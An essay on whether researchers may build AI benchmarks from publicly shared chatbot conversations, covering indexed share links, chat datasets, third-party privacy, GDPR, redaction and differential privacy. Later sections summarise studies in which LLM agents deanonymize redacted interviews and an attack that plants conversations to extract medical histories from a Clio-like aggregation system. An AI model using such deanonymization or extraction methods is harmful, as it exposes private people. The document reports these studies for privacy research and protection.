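A shared link opens a snapshot of the conversation and gives no access to the rest of the user's account. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a link from a personal account works for anyone who has it, and users can't restrict it to particular people or set an expiry date. OpenAI advises them to leave health information out of shared chats. The setting "Improve the model for everyone" doesn't affect links, so someone who has refused to let OpenAI train on her chats may still have one on a page that anyone with the link can open.

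Strangers can't guess the address, but they could find it if, for example, Marta's brother posted it on a forum. Crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines and archives, may also pick it up there. Companies can try to keep search engines away with a robots.txt file, which lists pages that crawlers should not open, or a "noindex" instruction not to list a page in search results. If a company uses both on the same page, a crawler that obeys robots.txt never opens the page and so never reads the noindex instruction. Google may then still list the address if another site links to it.

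Over the weekend before 27 July 2026, Reddit users found shared Claude chats through Google. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up* reports that at least 200 conversations appeared. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* (2026) reports that Claude's share pages had both a disallow rule and a noindex instruction on 27 July. It is unclear whether the noindex instruction was already there when Google listed the chats.

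Anthropic said search engines can find such links only after someone has shared them in a place like a forum or social media (Axios, *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search*, 2026). Google also suggested that people might have posted the links publicly (Horne, *Ever shared a Claude chat?*, 2026). Neither company showed who had posted them. The search results soon disappeared, but many of the pages stayed online for anyone with the address (Nolan, *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, 2026).

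### The chats marked "discoverable"

A year earlier, OpenAI had asked ChatGPT users about search engines. When they shared a chat, a small checkbox offered to "make this chat discoverable", and a less conspicuous line below it read "Allows it to be shown in web searches", according to The Keyword's *OpenAI removes an option that lets ChatGPT chats appear in Google search*. Users had to opt in twice, by picking a chat and then ticking the box, as OpenAI noted in a statement quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Flips Switch After Google Indexes Private Chats In Search*. As designed, this was better than most of the consent in this field, because OpenAI asked about one specific use at the moment of sharing and left the option off unless the user selected it.

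Fast Company found more than 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's results, some of them highly personal (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI first defended the label as "sufficiently clear" and then removed the option (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the option had given people too many chances to share things by accident. Some may have ticked the box thinking they were only sharing the chat with a friend.

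In August 2025, 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reported that a researcher had scraped almost 100,000 chats that Google had indexed. They included discussions of confidential contracts, questions about relationships and many requests for LinkedIn posts. Google removed the pages from its search results at OpenAI's request. But the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages, already had more than 100,000 ChatGPT chats, according to *ChatGPT Chats Were Indexed, Then Removed From Search, But Still Remain Online* (2025), an investigation by the marketing agency Growtika.

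The archive also had chats from other companies. The AI Incident Database's *I scraped every public LLM chat so you didn't have to* (2025) describes how a researcher searched the archive for every address that began like a chatbot's share link. The search led to 143,142 readable chats with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Copilot, Mistral and Qwen. Google had never indexed some of these companies' links. The Claude chats showed their creators' full names. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* reported a similar total. Anthropic says it doesn't give search engines a directory of shared chats, but the archive's list serves as a directory of the addresses it has saved.

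### Four datasets from public chats

| Dataset | Size | Where the builders found the chats | How others get the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT copy | About 90,000 conversations | ShareGPT's own interface | Download after accepting conditions |
| ShareChat | 142,808 conversations | Mainly the Internet Archive | Download, for non-commercial research |
| *sharetrawl* | 244,484 conversations | Archives, link scanners, code sites and forums | Download after approval by hand |
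| GrokSet | 182,707 threads | Public posts on X | From X, using a list of post numbers |

ShareGPT was a website where people published their ChatGPT conversations. Someone collected about 90,000 of these through the site's API, its interface for other programs, before the API closed. The *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K* gives no reason for the closure. Copies stayed in circulation, and the forum thread *ShareGPT implementation* shows that the developers of vLLM, software for running language models, were using ShareGPT conversations in their benchmarks in 2025. These benchmarks measure speed and use only the first two messages of each chat, so text of similar length that nobody had written in private would probably have worked as well.

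The ShareChat dataset contains conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude from April 2023 to October 2025. In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain that people often post share links on X, Reddit and Discord, but monitoring all these sites would be too much work. The team instead searched the Internet Archive for addresses that matched each company's share-link pattern, opened the pages in an automated browser and saved the text. They then used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details. A review board approved the collection. The licence limits the data to non-commercial research, and the team forbids attempts to identify anyone.

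Searching an archive saved labour but lost information that matters for consent. A forum thread shows who posted a link and why, while an archive search may return only the address and a copy of the page. Yan and colleagues describe the chats as ones that users "voluntarily generated and shared". That description fits Marta's chat, but it would fit equally well if she had posted the link to a million followers.

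*sharetrawl* extends ShareChat, which supplied 31% of the web addresses in *sharetrawl*. The maintainers add new chats every week and also search code sites, forums, social media and WeChat articles. Applicants must agree not to identify people, use the data commercially or pass it on, and to delete any chat that the maintainers later remove. These terms are stricter than ShareChat's, but the data is also more sensitive because the maintainers keep harmful content that other datasets redact and include each chat's original web address. AI models flagged 14,998 conversations as harmful, including 783 in a category for self-harm.

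A benchmark builder who published chats from this collection would break its ban on redistribution. However, its Creative Commons licence normally lets people share copies for non-commercial purposes, so the two sets of terms conflict. The licence covers only the compilation and the labels, and can't grant permission on behalf of the people who wrote the chats.

GrokSet comes from a more public setting, X, where users can bring Grok into a discussion by mentioning its account and everyone can read its answer. For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 1,098,394 posts from March to early October 2025, many of them about elections, wars and vaccines. They released their annotations and each post's ID, but not its text. Other researchers must fetch the text from X and can't retrieve posts that their writers have deleted. Migliarini and colleagues chose this format to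 respect privacy and the "right to be forgotten". It also makes the researchers who fetch the posts responsible for complying with the law.

### The case for using public chats

The simplest argument for permission is that the users published these chats themselves. Someone pressed a button to create each link in the dataset, and Yan and colleagues did not bypass a password or enter anyone's account. Journalists and historians also quote public web pages without asking permission.

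Public links also give outside researchers newer material. The maintainers of *sharetrawl* complain that public chat datasets lag behind real use by six to twelve months. By September 2026, their own dataset had 104,778 conversations dated that year. Some may be older, because the maintainers use the capture date when they don't know when a chat took place. The dataset also includes 2,126 conversations with Manus, an agent that carries out long tasks. WildChat's short chats are a poor guide to how agents behave.

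Yan and colleagues also argue that ShareChat's conversations are more realistic because users wrote first and shared afterwards. They describe most earlier datasets as "forced" sharing and, like *Bowling with ChatGPT*, suspect that observation changed what people typed. ShareChat's conversations are indeed longer, averaging 4.62 turns compared with 1.61 in the version of WildChat that the team used.

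The evidence on behaviour gives this argument less support. OpenAI's filter flagged only 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat as toxic, less than half of WildChat's rate. If observation had made WildChat's users more polite, WildChat should have had the lower rate. Yan and colleagues attribute ShareChat's low rate to selection, since people share chats that they consider suitable for others to see. They accept that ShareChat replaces one bias with another and recommend using both kinds of dataset.

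### The case against

The people whose conversations are in ShareChat wrote freely because nobody had told them about the dataset. A researcher who cites their lack of awareness as evidence that the data is realistic can't also treat them as having agreed to the study.

Companies warn users that anyone with a link to a chat can open it, but that warning doesn't give whoever finds the link permission to build a dataset from the chat. Search Engine Journal recommends treating a share link as a public web page from the moment it exists. That is sensible advice for Marta, but it doesn't entitle a researcher to treat her page as public. In terms of contextual integrity, the link carries information from Marta to her brother, and a dataset sends it to recipients neither of them knows. The researcher who collected the 143,142 links from the Internet Archive thought that most people who used the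 share feature would not have expected others to be able to find their links.

The other difficulty is that deleting a link does not delete existing copies of the chat. If Marta deletes hers, OpenAI stops serving the page, but a copy that her brother has saved to his own account remains, as does one in a dataset that a researcher has already downloaded. A copy in a web archive may remain too. She cannot ask anyone to remove a copy she does not know about, so a chat shared for one evening may stay in a collection permanently.

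European law supports part of this objection. The GDPR has no general exemption for information that is already public, so a researcher who copies Marta's page still needs a lawful basis. The GDPR also gives health information special protection, except for details that a person has "manifestly made public". In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice limited this exception to people who had knowingly chosen to make the details available to an unlimited number of others, so a text message to a brother doesn't qualify. Marta could not waive Tom's protection in any case, because the exception covers only what people reveal about themselves.

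### What different kinds of sharing support

People who post a chat on a public forum want strangers to read it. That is good evidence that they would accept others quoting or discussing it, and fair evidence that they would accept a study that counts it among thousands. It is weaker evidence that they would accept its use in a benchmark, whose users may send the same text to many companies for years. The subject of the chat also matters. Someone who posts about a bereavement may want sympathy that week and privacy later, while a chat about a software bug can usually go into a benchmark with little harm to the person who posted it. The researcher also has to check that the poster wrote the chat, since anyone who receives a link can post it.

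Of the four datasets, GrokSet has the strongest claim to users' permission, because its users were talking to Grok publicly and can still delete what they wrote. But deletions would be a problem for a benchmark, which needs a fixed set of items. As people deleted posts, the test would shrink, and a score from March would no longer cover the same items as one from October. Builders could rescore older models on the remaining items if they had stored the models' replies item by item.

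Sending someone a chat link privately gives them permission to read it and nothing more. Anthropic said that search engines would not index links sent in private messages, so users had some reason to feel safe. If such a link ends up in a collection anyway, the sender's silence is not evidence of consent, because she probably does not know it is there.

Chats that reached Google through the "discoverable" box are harder to judge. Some users surely understood the box and wanted an audience, but nobody can tell which ones. OpenAI concluded that too many had shared by accident, and anyone building a benchmark from the scraped copies today can know that. The builder can't easily ask the users, because ChatGPT's shared links are anonymous by default. There is even less evidence that the Claude users whose chats appeared in 2026 consented, since all that is known about most of them is that they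 created a link.

A large collection can mix links that people posted publicly with links they shared privately. The sources for *sharetrawl* include urlscan.io and AlienVault OTX, which collect web addresses so that people can check them for security threats. If a company's mail filter submits a link from a private email for checking, the link could end up in such a collection without anyone having posted it. Nobody has published an estimate of how many shared chats reached a dataset this way.

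The maintainers record which source led to a chat for about 63% of the conversations they have scored for harm. They also keep a reference to the exact archive copy, scan or public post where they found it. That reference may lead to the username of the person who posted the chat, which adds a privacy risk. But it would also let a benchmark builder exclude every chat that came from an archive or a scanner, keep those that users had posted themselves, and ask them for permission in the same thread.

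## What is owed to people named in someone else's chat?

Even a user who reads and accepts every term consents only for herself. Tom wrote to Marta in confidence, and their manager does not know about his illness. Nobody has asked for Tom's consent, though he has the most to lose if the chat becomes a public benchmark item and someone at the hospital recognises it.

In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) searched WildChat's English conversations for personal disclosures. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes one of their examples, a journalist who shared WhatsApp messages containing other people's information to get help with an article. The journalist had to accept WildChat's terms to use the chatbot. The people in the messages may have expected to appear in an article, but they had no reason to expect to appear in a public dataset.

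### How often other people appear

Mireshghallah and colleagues found that requests for help with writing often included private emails and texts copied word for word, especially about work and money. One user who wanted a recommendation letter gave the student's university and a mark of 76. The team tried to count these quoted messages but dropped the category because GPT-4 labelled them too inaccurately.

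An earlier study of ShareGPT conversations, *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), also gives no rate, but describes such disclosures as common in tasks involving friends, colleagues or clients. One user replaced every name in a set of patients' messages with a placeholder before pasting them in. In *Whistledown*, McMurray and Tirmazi (2025) report similar care among people testing their company's privacy app, who swapped in fake names by hand when they asked about people they knew.

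*Bowling with ChatGPT* provides the closest thing to a measurement of how often chats contain information about other people. In its donated histories, GPT-4o found information about family or friends in 12.8% of turns. That figure may be too high. The percentages for the five most common types of personal data add up to almost 60%, yet only 22% of turns contained any personal data. Either those turns typically contained several types at once, or the percentages refer only to turns with personal data, in which case the figure for family and friends is about 2.8% of all turns, which is still about 23,000 of the dataset's 825,000. The category also leaves out colleagues and patients, and it presumably includes harmless remarks such as "my brother likes chess".

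### Interdependent privacy

Researchers use the term interdependent privacy for situations in which one person's privacy depends on what other people do. Cambridge Analytica, for example, got Facebook data about people who had agreed to take a survey and about their friends, who had not agreed to anything. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) points out that many technical protections assume people can keep their information private by not sharing it. That assumption fails when a user tells a chatbot about someone else.

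The same paper argues that the information in a text often cannot be matched, piece by piece, to single owners. This also counts against giving everyone in a story a veto. Her sister's death is part of Marta's own life, and she should be able to talk about it without her whole family's permission. She has a weaker claim to Tom's message, because he wrote it and told her things his manager does not know. His exact wording is also easier to recognise than her summary would be. He probably owns the copyright in it too, so Marta could not license it to a dataset builder even if the site's terms asked her to.

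Hussain and colleagues built their benchmark to test whether language models can reason about information that concerns several people. They started with 493 short descriptions of privacy problems, each naming one person the data was about. A model expanded these to include a primary subject, at least one secondary subject, why the data concerned all of them, and how sharing it would affect the secondary subjects. After checks, 97 everyday scenarios remained, involving things like group photos, contact lists and shared messages. In this format, Marta's chat might have Tom as its primary subject and Marta and her sister as secondary subjects.

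The team tested eight open models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. More than 90% of the time, six of them correctly identified the data as belonging to several people, but seven of the eight scored below about 74% at identifying the secondary subjects. The two largest Qwen models rated 91% to 96% of the scenarios inappropriate to share, although they often failed to list everyone affected.

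The high scores are less impressive than they look. In every case, several people co-owned the data and sharing it was inappropriate, so a model that objected to everything would have scored perfectly on both questions. These models are also old, and newer ones may do better. But the weakness at naming people matters for anyone who wants to screen chats automatically, because a filter could correctly flag Marta's chat as involving other people, remove Tom, and miss her sister.

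### Which harms and remedies researchers have studied

Most research on this problem concerns people who use an assistant together. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies and found 118 risks in five groups: confusing one speaker with another, leaking information between people, coordinating a group badly, obeying the wrong person, and disturbing relationships. Of the 123 roles other people played in these cases, only 8 belonged to people who, like Tom, appeared only in someone else's data. Another 15 belonged to people whom a microphone or camera picked up, or who were exposed to what the assistant said or did.

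The review describes harms to people in Tom's position that go beyond disclosure. An assistant with access to someone's emails, messages and calendar can combine scattered details to infer sensitive things about that person's friends. A published collection of chats might allow similar inferences if one user mentions the same colleague in several conversations.

Researchers had built or tested a remedy for 32 of the 118 risks and had only proposed one for another 70. Chen and colleagues found none for the remaining 16. The tested remedies for people who had not chosen to take part mostly limit what a device captures, for example by cropping camera images or filtering out other voices. Proposals include visible recording signs and a way for bystanders to opt out. These ideas assume that the person is nearby and can notice the device, but Tom was at home on sick leave when Marta pasted in his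 message.

These counts reflect what researchers have studied, not how often each harm occurs. The review covers assistants in use, so it includes little about what happens when someone later publishes the conversations.

### Agreeing to be present

One study shows how researchers can go back and ask the people involved. For *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026), Borges built an AI agent called Liv and added it to nine group chats on WhatsApp and Signal. In one group, a friend posted a photo of her baby and felt hurt when Liv did not react. She had agreed to have Liv in the group, but nobody had explained that it could keep messages and images in a memory that belonged to one member. Borges and Gill conclude that agreeing to an agent's presence is different from agreeing to let it process what people write.

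Their own study had a similar gap. Twelve group members had agreed to answer questions about Liv, but that consent did not clearly cover analysis of their WhatsApp messages. Before submitting the paper, the researchers asked everyone whose messages they wanted to use for permission, with separate questions about messages written after Liv arrived, earlier messages, and quotations. All thirteen people agreed, and the paper reports only data that their answers covered. The researchers also showed the mother the passages about her, translated into her first language. She could ask for changes or have the passages removed, but she approved them.

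The data does not include people who had left the groups, refused to join one with Liv in it, or quietly dropped out. Borges and Gill acknowledge that this probably makes reactions to the agent look warmer than they were. A benchmark that used only group chats where everyone had consented would have the same problem.

This was also an unusually easy case, because the thirteen people were Borges's friends and he knew how to reach them. Liv had already processed their messages by the time he asked, so the second round of consent could authorise only the research. It covered only the people who wrote messages, not those mentioned in them. Tom is further from having consented than any of the thirteen, since he never even agreed to have a chatbot present.

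### What the law requires

Marta's own use of the chatbot probably falls outside the GDPR, which exempts purely personal activities, but publishing the chat does not. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer had written on her web page that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. The EU's Court of Justice treated this as health data and held that the exemption did not cover publication to an unlimited audience. The case predates the GDPR, but the exemption has hardly changed.

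Article 14 of the GDPR applies when an organisation gets someone's personal data from someone else. The organisation must tell that person who it is, what kinds of data it has, where it got the data, why and on what legal basis it is using the data, and what rights the person has. It must normally do this within a month, or by the time it first shares the data with someone else if that is sooner. The article doesn't require the organisation to ask permission, but the person needs to know about the use to be able to object to it.

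The GDPR has broad exceptions to its notice requirement. An organisation can skip the notice if giving it is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, particularly for scientific research or statistics, or if it would seriously impair the purpose of the work. The preamble lists the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards in place as factors to consider. Under another article, an organisation need not collect extra data just to identify someone. A researcher with a million chats and a few first names therefore has a good argument for not contacting everybody. The argument is weaker for a finished benchmark of a thousand items, which a small team could read in full, although the team might still have no way of finding the people named in it.

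An organisation that relies on the exception must protect people in other ways, including by publishing the information it would have given them, for instance on a web page. The exception removes only the duty to notify, so the organisation still needs a lawful basis for using Tom's data and, because the data concerns his health, one of the special exceptions for sensitive information. Marta's consent does not meet either requirement. The GDPR does not protect Marta's sister because she is dead, but national laws may.

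The United States has no general duty of this kind. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, mainly binds healthcare providers and insurers. Marta works in a hospital, but Tom told her about his illness as a friend, so HIPAA probably would not help him. California's right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the person making the request, but the company got Tom's information from Marta. In some states he could sue over the publication of private facts, but he would have to discover the item and show that readers could tell it was about him.

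### Four ways to handle Marta's chat

Suppose a team wants to use Marta's chat, which names Tom, to test whether a model encourages unhealthy attachment. The test checks the model's replies for flattery, claimed emotions and offers to replace human company. The team could ask Tom for consent, redact his details, rewrite them, or exclude the chat.

Asking Tom is the only option that gives him a choice. But the team doesn't know who he is, and finding out would mean collecting more information about him. Marta could ask, but she would have to tell a sick friend that she had pasted his message into a chatbot. Many users would rather withdraw the chat. The test would then contain mostly conversations about people the user gets along with, and few about estranged parents or hostile bosses.

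Redaction keeps more of the original conversation. Removing Tom's name would not protect him from colleagues who know about his sick leave, so the team would have to cut his whole message and edit the chatbot's first draft, which probably mentions his treatment. The remaining text would still show Marta's grief and her complaint that the draft sounded cold. But a new model might respond to the gaps by requesting the missing message instead of answering her, or by treating the conversation as a test.

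Rewriting means replacing Tom's situation with a different one that leads to the same conversation. He could become a neighbour recovering from a heart operation. Marta says that her sister died of the same cancer, so the team would have to change the sister's illness to match. If the changes go far enough, this protects Tom from readers of the benchmark, but not from whoever reads the original to rewrite it. Rewriting also makes the benchmark less realistic, since the new version may be easier or harder than the real one. The team could measure this difference by running several models on both versions before release and comparing how often they fail.

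Excluding the chat protects Tom best, especially if software removes it before any person reads it. Losing one chat would barely affect the benchmark, but excluding every chat that mentions someone else would remove most requests for advice about friends, relatives and colleagues, and with them many of the conversations in which a chatbot might try to take those people's place. Invented conversations can fill part of the gap. *MuPPET* (2026), a test of whether an assistant keeps personal information private in a group chat among coworkers, uses conversations generated from a topic, one person's private information and a question about work. This method suits a test of whether a model would reveal Tom's illness to his manager, but it is less useful for finding out how models respond to real grief.

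For a public benchmark, rewriting the chat seems best because none of the three checks depends on the facts about Tom. If the team can't disguise him without spoiling the conversation, it should leave the chat out. A company that replays the chat automatically on its own servers has less reason to rewrite it, since nobody new reads about Tom, but it still owes him a lawful basis and a public notice.

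### Public figures and accusations

These options work less well when the test depends on who the person is. If a user asks whether a prime minister kept an election promise, replacing the name would make the question unanswerable. The politician has also chosen a public role, and people must be able to discuss it without permission. That argument covers only public conduct. A nurse who mentions the prime minister's test results is disclosing a patient's medical information, and the patient's fame makes the disclosure more damaging. A benchmark builder can keep the name when the question is about the person's public role and treat private details as they would treat Tom's.

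Chats that accuse someone are harder to handle. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her husband hits her and asks whether she should leave. Asking the husband for permission could put her in danger, and so could sending him the notice that Article 14 of the GDPR normally requires. Publishing the chat with identifying details could also endanger her, and would repeat a serious, untested claim about him. The GDPR also places special restrictions on data about criminal offences. Yet excluding every accusation would prevent testers from checking how models respond to people who report abuse, and would in effect make what they can study depend on the accused person's interests.

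The test usually depends on the situation, not the husband's identity, so a thorough rewrite can protect both people. This is harder when the allegation concerns an employer and the details make it credible, such as the dates of falsified safety inspections at a particular factory. Changing those details may also change what counts as a good answer. If the team needs them to score the reply, it can keep the item in a private test with the user's permission and strict limits on access. It should not publish the allegation just because it makes a good test question.

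## Can removing or rewriting personal details stand in for consent?

Rewriting can protect Tom, whom a benchmark team usually can't ask. Companies also rely on de-identification when they haven't asked the user, as the research clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies show. De-identification can replace Marta's consent only if it stops others from working out who she is and she has no other good reason to object.

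### How automated redaction works

Redaction software finds personal details in two main ways. It searches for patterns to find details with a regular form, such as the @ sign in an email address or the number of digits on a bank card. Names have no regular form, so a small language model predicts from the surrounding words whether a word refers to a person, a place or an organisation. This is called named entity recognition.

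For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues ran both kinds of search through Presidio, a free Microsoft tool. They used the spaCy software library to recognize names and added rules of their own. They searched for details such as names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web addresses. They list ten languages that they covered, out of the 68 in the dataset.

Even accurate software for removing personal details leaves many people exposed in a large dataset. Suppose 1% of a million chats contain a direct identifier, such as a full name or a phone number, and the software catches 95% of them. That leaves 500 of the 10,000 chats exposed. Chats with several identifiers are harder to clean. If a chat contains ten, and the software has a 95% chance of catching each one independently, it catches all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

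A small team could check a whole benchmark by hand. In the same example, a random sample of a thousand from the million chats would contain an average of 0.5 exposed chats after redaction. But a benchmark about emotional attachment selects personal conversations rather than sampling at random, and these probably contain more identifiers than requests for code.

### What an audit of WildChat found

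In 2024, Mireshghallah and colleagues looked for personal details that redaction had left in WildChat. They sampled 5,000 English conversations, one per hashed IP address, and ran a second, commercial detector on them. It detected personally identifying information in more than 70% of queries, mostly names of people and organisations. About half of the translation requests contained such information.

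The 70% figure includes queries that exposed nobody. Many people used WildChat to write stories, and the detector can't distinguish fictional characters from real people. It also mislabelled pieces of code as web addresses. The less common findings are more worrying, because almost all the email, physical and IP addresses that the team inspected were correctly labelled, and many belonged to real people. The team dropped the passport category because the detector made so many errors in it, but one of the numbers the detector had marked was a real passport number.

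The team also used GPT-4 to look for 11 kinds of sensitive content that redaction software isn't designed to find. Almost 15% of queries mentioned a sensitive subject that does not count as personally identifying information, such as sexual preferences or drug use. Hobbies and habits appeared in 8.7% of conversations, healthcare in 4.1%, and politics or religion in 0.7%. In a hand check of 20 conversations per topic, GPT-4's labels were right 87% of the time on average. The check covered only conversations that GPT-4 had labelled, so it doesn't estimate how many GPT-4 missed.

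Later evidence from ShareChat is more encouraging about direct identifiers. Yan and colleagues also used Presidio, then had a language model check 1.3 million redacted messages for remaining personal information. It flagged about 5% of them, but when the researchers reviewed 50 flagged entries by hand, only 3.7% of the flags were correct. If that rate held throughout, about 2,300 flagged messages would still have contained personal information. The team reports removing messages with remaining privacy concerns before release, but nobody reviewed a sample of the messages the model had not flagged.

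### Identifying people from what remains

WildChat's hashed IP addresses let researchers link one person's chats, and the browser details and language settings that Zhao and colleagues also published make the matching more precise. The team could have left out all of this metadata, but researchers can sometimes link chats from the text alone.

Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested whether chats by the same person could be linked, using 172,509 WildChat conversations. For each recent chat, they searched for the older chat closest to it in meaning and guessed that the same person had written both. They used the metadata only to check their guesses. They correctly linked at least one recent chat for up to about 10% of the users who had older chats, while wrongly matching no more than 10% of the users who had none. Random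 guessing linked at most 1%. Software that removed identifiers or changed the writing style made little difference. These links connect a chat to other chats, not to a legal name, but any of those other chats may contain the name.

AI agents that search the web can also find names directly. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 redacted interviews with professionals about their use of AI, 125 of them with scientists. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) linked six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific scientific works, which in some cases identified the person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that examined 33 of the scientists' interviews and named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of the names correct and report that this kind of search costs $1 to $4 per profile.

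Scientists are unusually easy to find because they publish descriptions of their work. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tried to identify the participants in all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. That count depends on the researchers' judgement, since Anthropic has not released the participants' names.

There is less evidence about ordinary chats. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most 12 people, with names, email addresses and file paths masked. The agent correctly named one of the people, though no single detail was enough to do so. A rough location and an affiliation left many candidates, a role and a research topic narrowed these to a small group, and the dates of events in the chats matched one person's public career. Most of the other conversations led only to broad groups.

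Wen and Li studied how well different kinds of editing protect people. They needed transcripts whose subjects they knew, so they had a model write 822 fictional interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. They then edited 143 of the interviews in several ways and tested whether 12 model configurations could identify the people they were based on.

| Editing | Characters changed | Average success of the 12 configurations |
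|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Masking names with Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Cutting phrases that a trained model marked as identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replacing facts with plausible false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After masking, at least one configuration still identified the person in 85.3% of the transcripts. The risk for an average chatbot user can't be inferred from this figure, because the 143 transcripts included only those in which some configuration had already identified the person, and their subjects had publicised their own careers. The result still shows why masking names does so little to protect people who are easy to find. An ordinary phrase that combines a job, a project and a period of time can be enough to identify them.

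A web search might turn up nothing about Marta, who has no published papers. But her colleagues could recognize her without a search, because they know who works in the pharmacy, whose sister died and who is on sick leave. Her safety therefore depends on whether any of them reads the chat.

### Publishing patterns instead of chats

One alternative is to release only what many chats have in common. Anthropic does this with a system called Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model first summarises each conversation, for example by stating its topic, with instructions to leave out private information. The system then groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. Another model gives each remaining group a title and a description, and a final check removes any description that contains private information. Marta's chat might end up in a group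 titled "Help writing to ill colleagues".

Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to include details that could point to a 15-person business as well as to an individual. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. When they tested the system on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they knew, it reproduced the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

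These protections can fail against a determined attacker. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran their own copy of Clio and planted specially written conversations among the others. Knowing only an invented patient's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the patient's medical history in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic questioned how feasible such an attack would be in practice but acknowledged the risk and described safeguards it was exploring. A later audit of data Anthropic had shared with outside researchers did not re-identify anyone, but Annamalai and colleagues object that it did not consider attackers who plant conversations.

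Aggregation also makes mistakes harder to notice. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups study Claude conversations through the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, without seeing the text. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the chats. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on the Claude conversations, as Anthropic (2026) reports, and nobody could read them to find out why.

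Aggregation can show a benchmark builder that people often ask for help writing to ill colleagues, and perhaps how often the replies go wrong. But a benchmark item needs a prompt for a new model to answer, and aggregation leaves only a title and a percentage.

### Rewritten and synthetic conversations

A benchmark builder who needs text can paraphrase a real chat or write a new one modelled on it. Paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps the facts, so it protects people only to the extent that their wording identified them. In Wen and Li's test, models still identified people about three-fifths as often after masking and paraphrasing as they had from the unedited text, although the editing changed very little of the text. Changing the facts protected people better, and stopped all 12 configurations from identifying the person in 44 of the 143 transcripts. But some models detected that a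 false detail contradicted the rest of the transcript, treated it as a transcription error and still named the right person.

False details can also point to somebody else. If a builder moves Marta to a different hospital, the new version may happen to fit a pharmacist who works there. When the right name had appeared in the search results but the model chose another answer, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time.

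A synthetic conversation may be no safer than a rewritten one. Wen and Li asked 30 people to tell their synthetic interviews from real ones, and 49.3% of the answers were right, no better than chance. But the best models named the real person behind 47% to 48% of all 822 synthetic transcripts, because each transcript was based on one person's biography.

Builders can reduce this risk by drawing on many people at once:

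1. Collect permitted chats in which models made the same kind of mistake.
2. Describe what led to the mistake, such as a user mentioning a bereavement after criticising a draft, without including anyone's details.
3. Invent a new person and new facts that fit the description.
4. Compare the result with the original chats and discard anything too similar.
5. As with a rewritten chat, compare models' failure rates on both versions before release.

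The last step matters because a chat can look real to people without having the same effect on a model. If a model flatters the user in 12% of the real chats and 7% of the synthetic ones, the public test makes it look safer than it is. The test might still rank models correctly if all their scores fell by a similar amount. Wen and Li measured how well editing hid people's identities, but not how much less useful it made the text, and they call for future studies to measure both.

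De-identification can also change whose chats are in the test. Yan and colleagues used name recognition that supported 11 languages, so they dropped every conversation written mostly in any other language. Together with the privacy checks, this removed 8% of messages. People who chat in Polish or Hindi gain privacy, but a benchmark built from the remaining conversations can't show how models treat people who write in those languages.

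### What differential privacy guarantees

Redaction and rewriting come with no guarantee, because a new model or a newly published fact can undo them. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, provides a mathematical one. It applies to a procedure that uses chance, such as publishing a count after adding a random number to it. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one includes Marta's data. A procedure *M* satisfies the definition if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*,

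Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

Under differential privacy, including Marta's chat in the data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give stronger protection. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that Marta's chat is in the data. If ε is 0.1, no published result can raise that estimate above 52.5%. If ε is 1, the limit is 73%. If ε is 10, the limit is 99.995%, which is almost no protection. A company that advertises differential privacy without stating ε therefore tells its users very little about how well they are protected.

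The protection reduces accuracy. To publish how many users received a flattering reply, a company could count each user at most once and add random noise with an average size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the published number would be off by about 10 on average. That hardly matters if the true count is 4,000, but it makes a count of three meaningless. Alignment testers often care most about rare failures, so they lose more than someone studying common ones.

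The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. If it covers a single conversation and Marta has had 50, it weakens from ε to 50ε for all of them together. Similarly, if three colleagues mention Tom's illness, it weakens to 3ε for what they reveal together.

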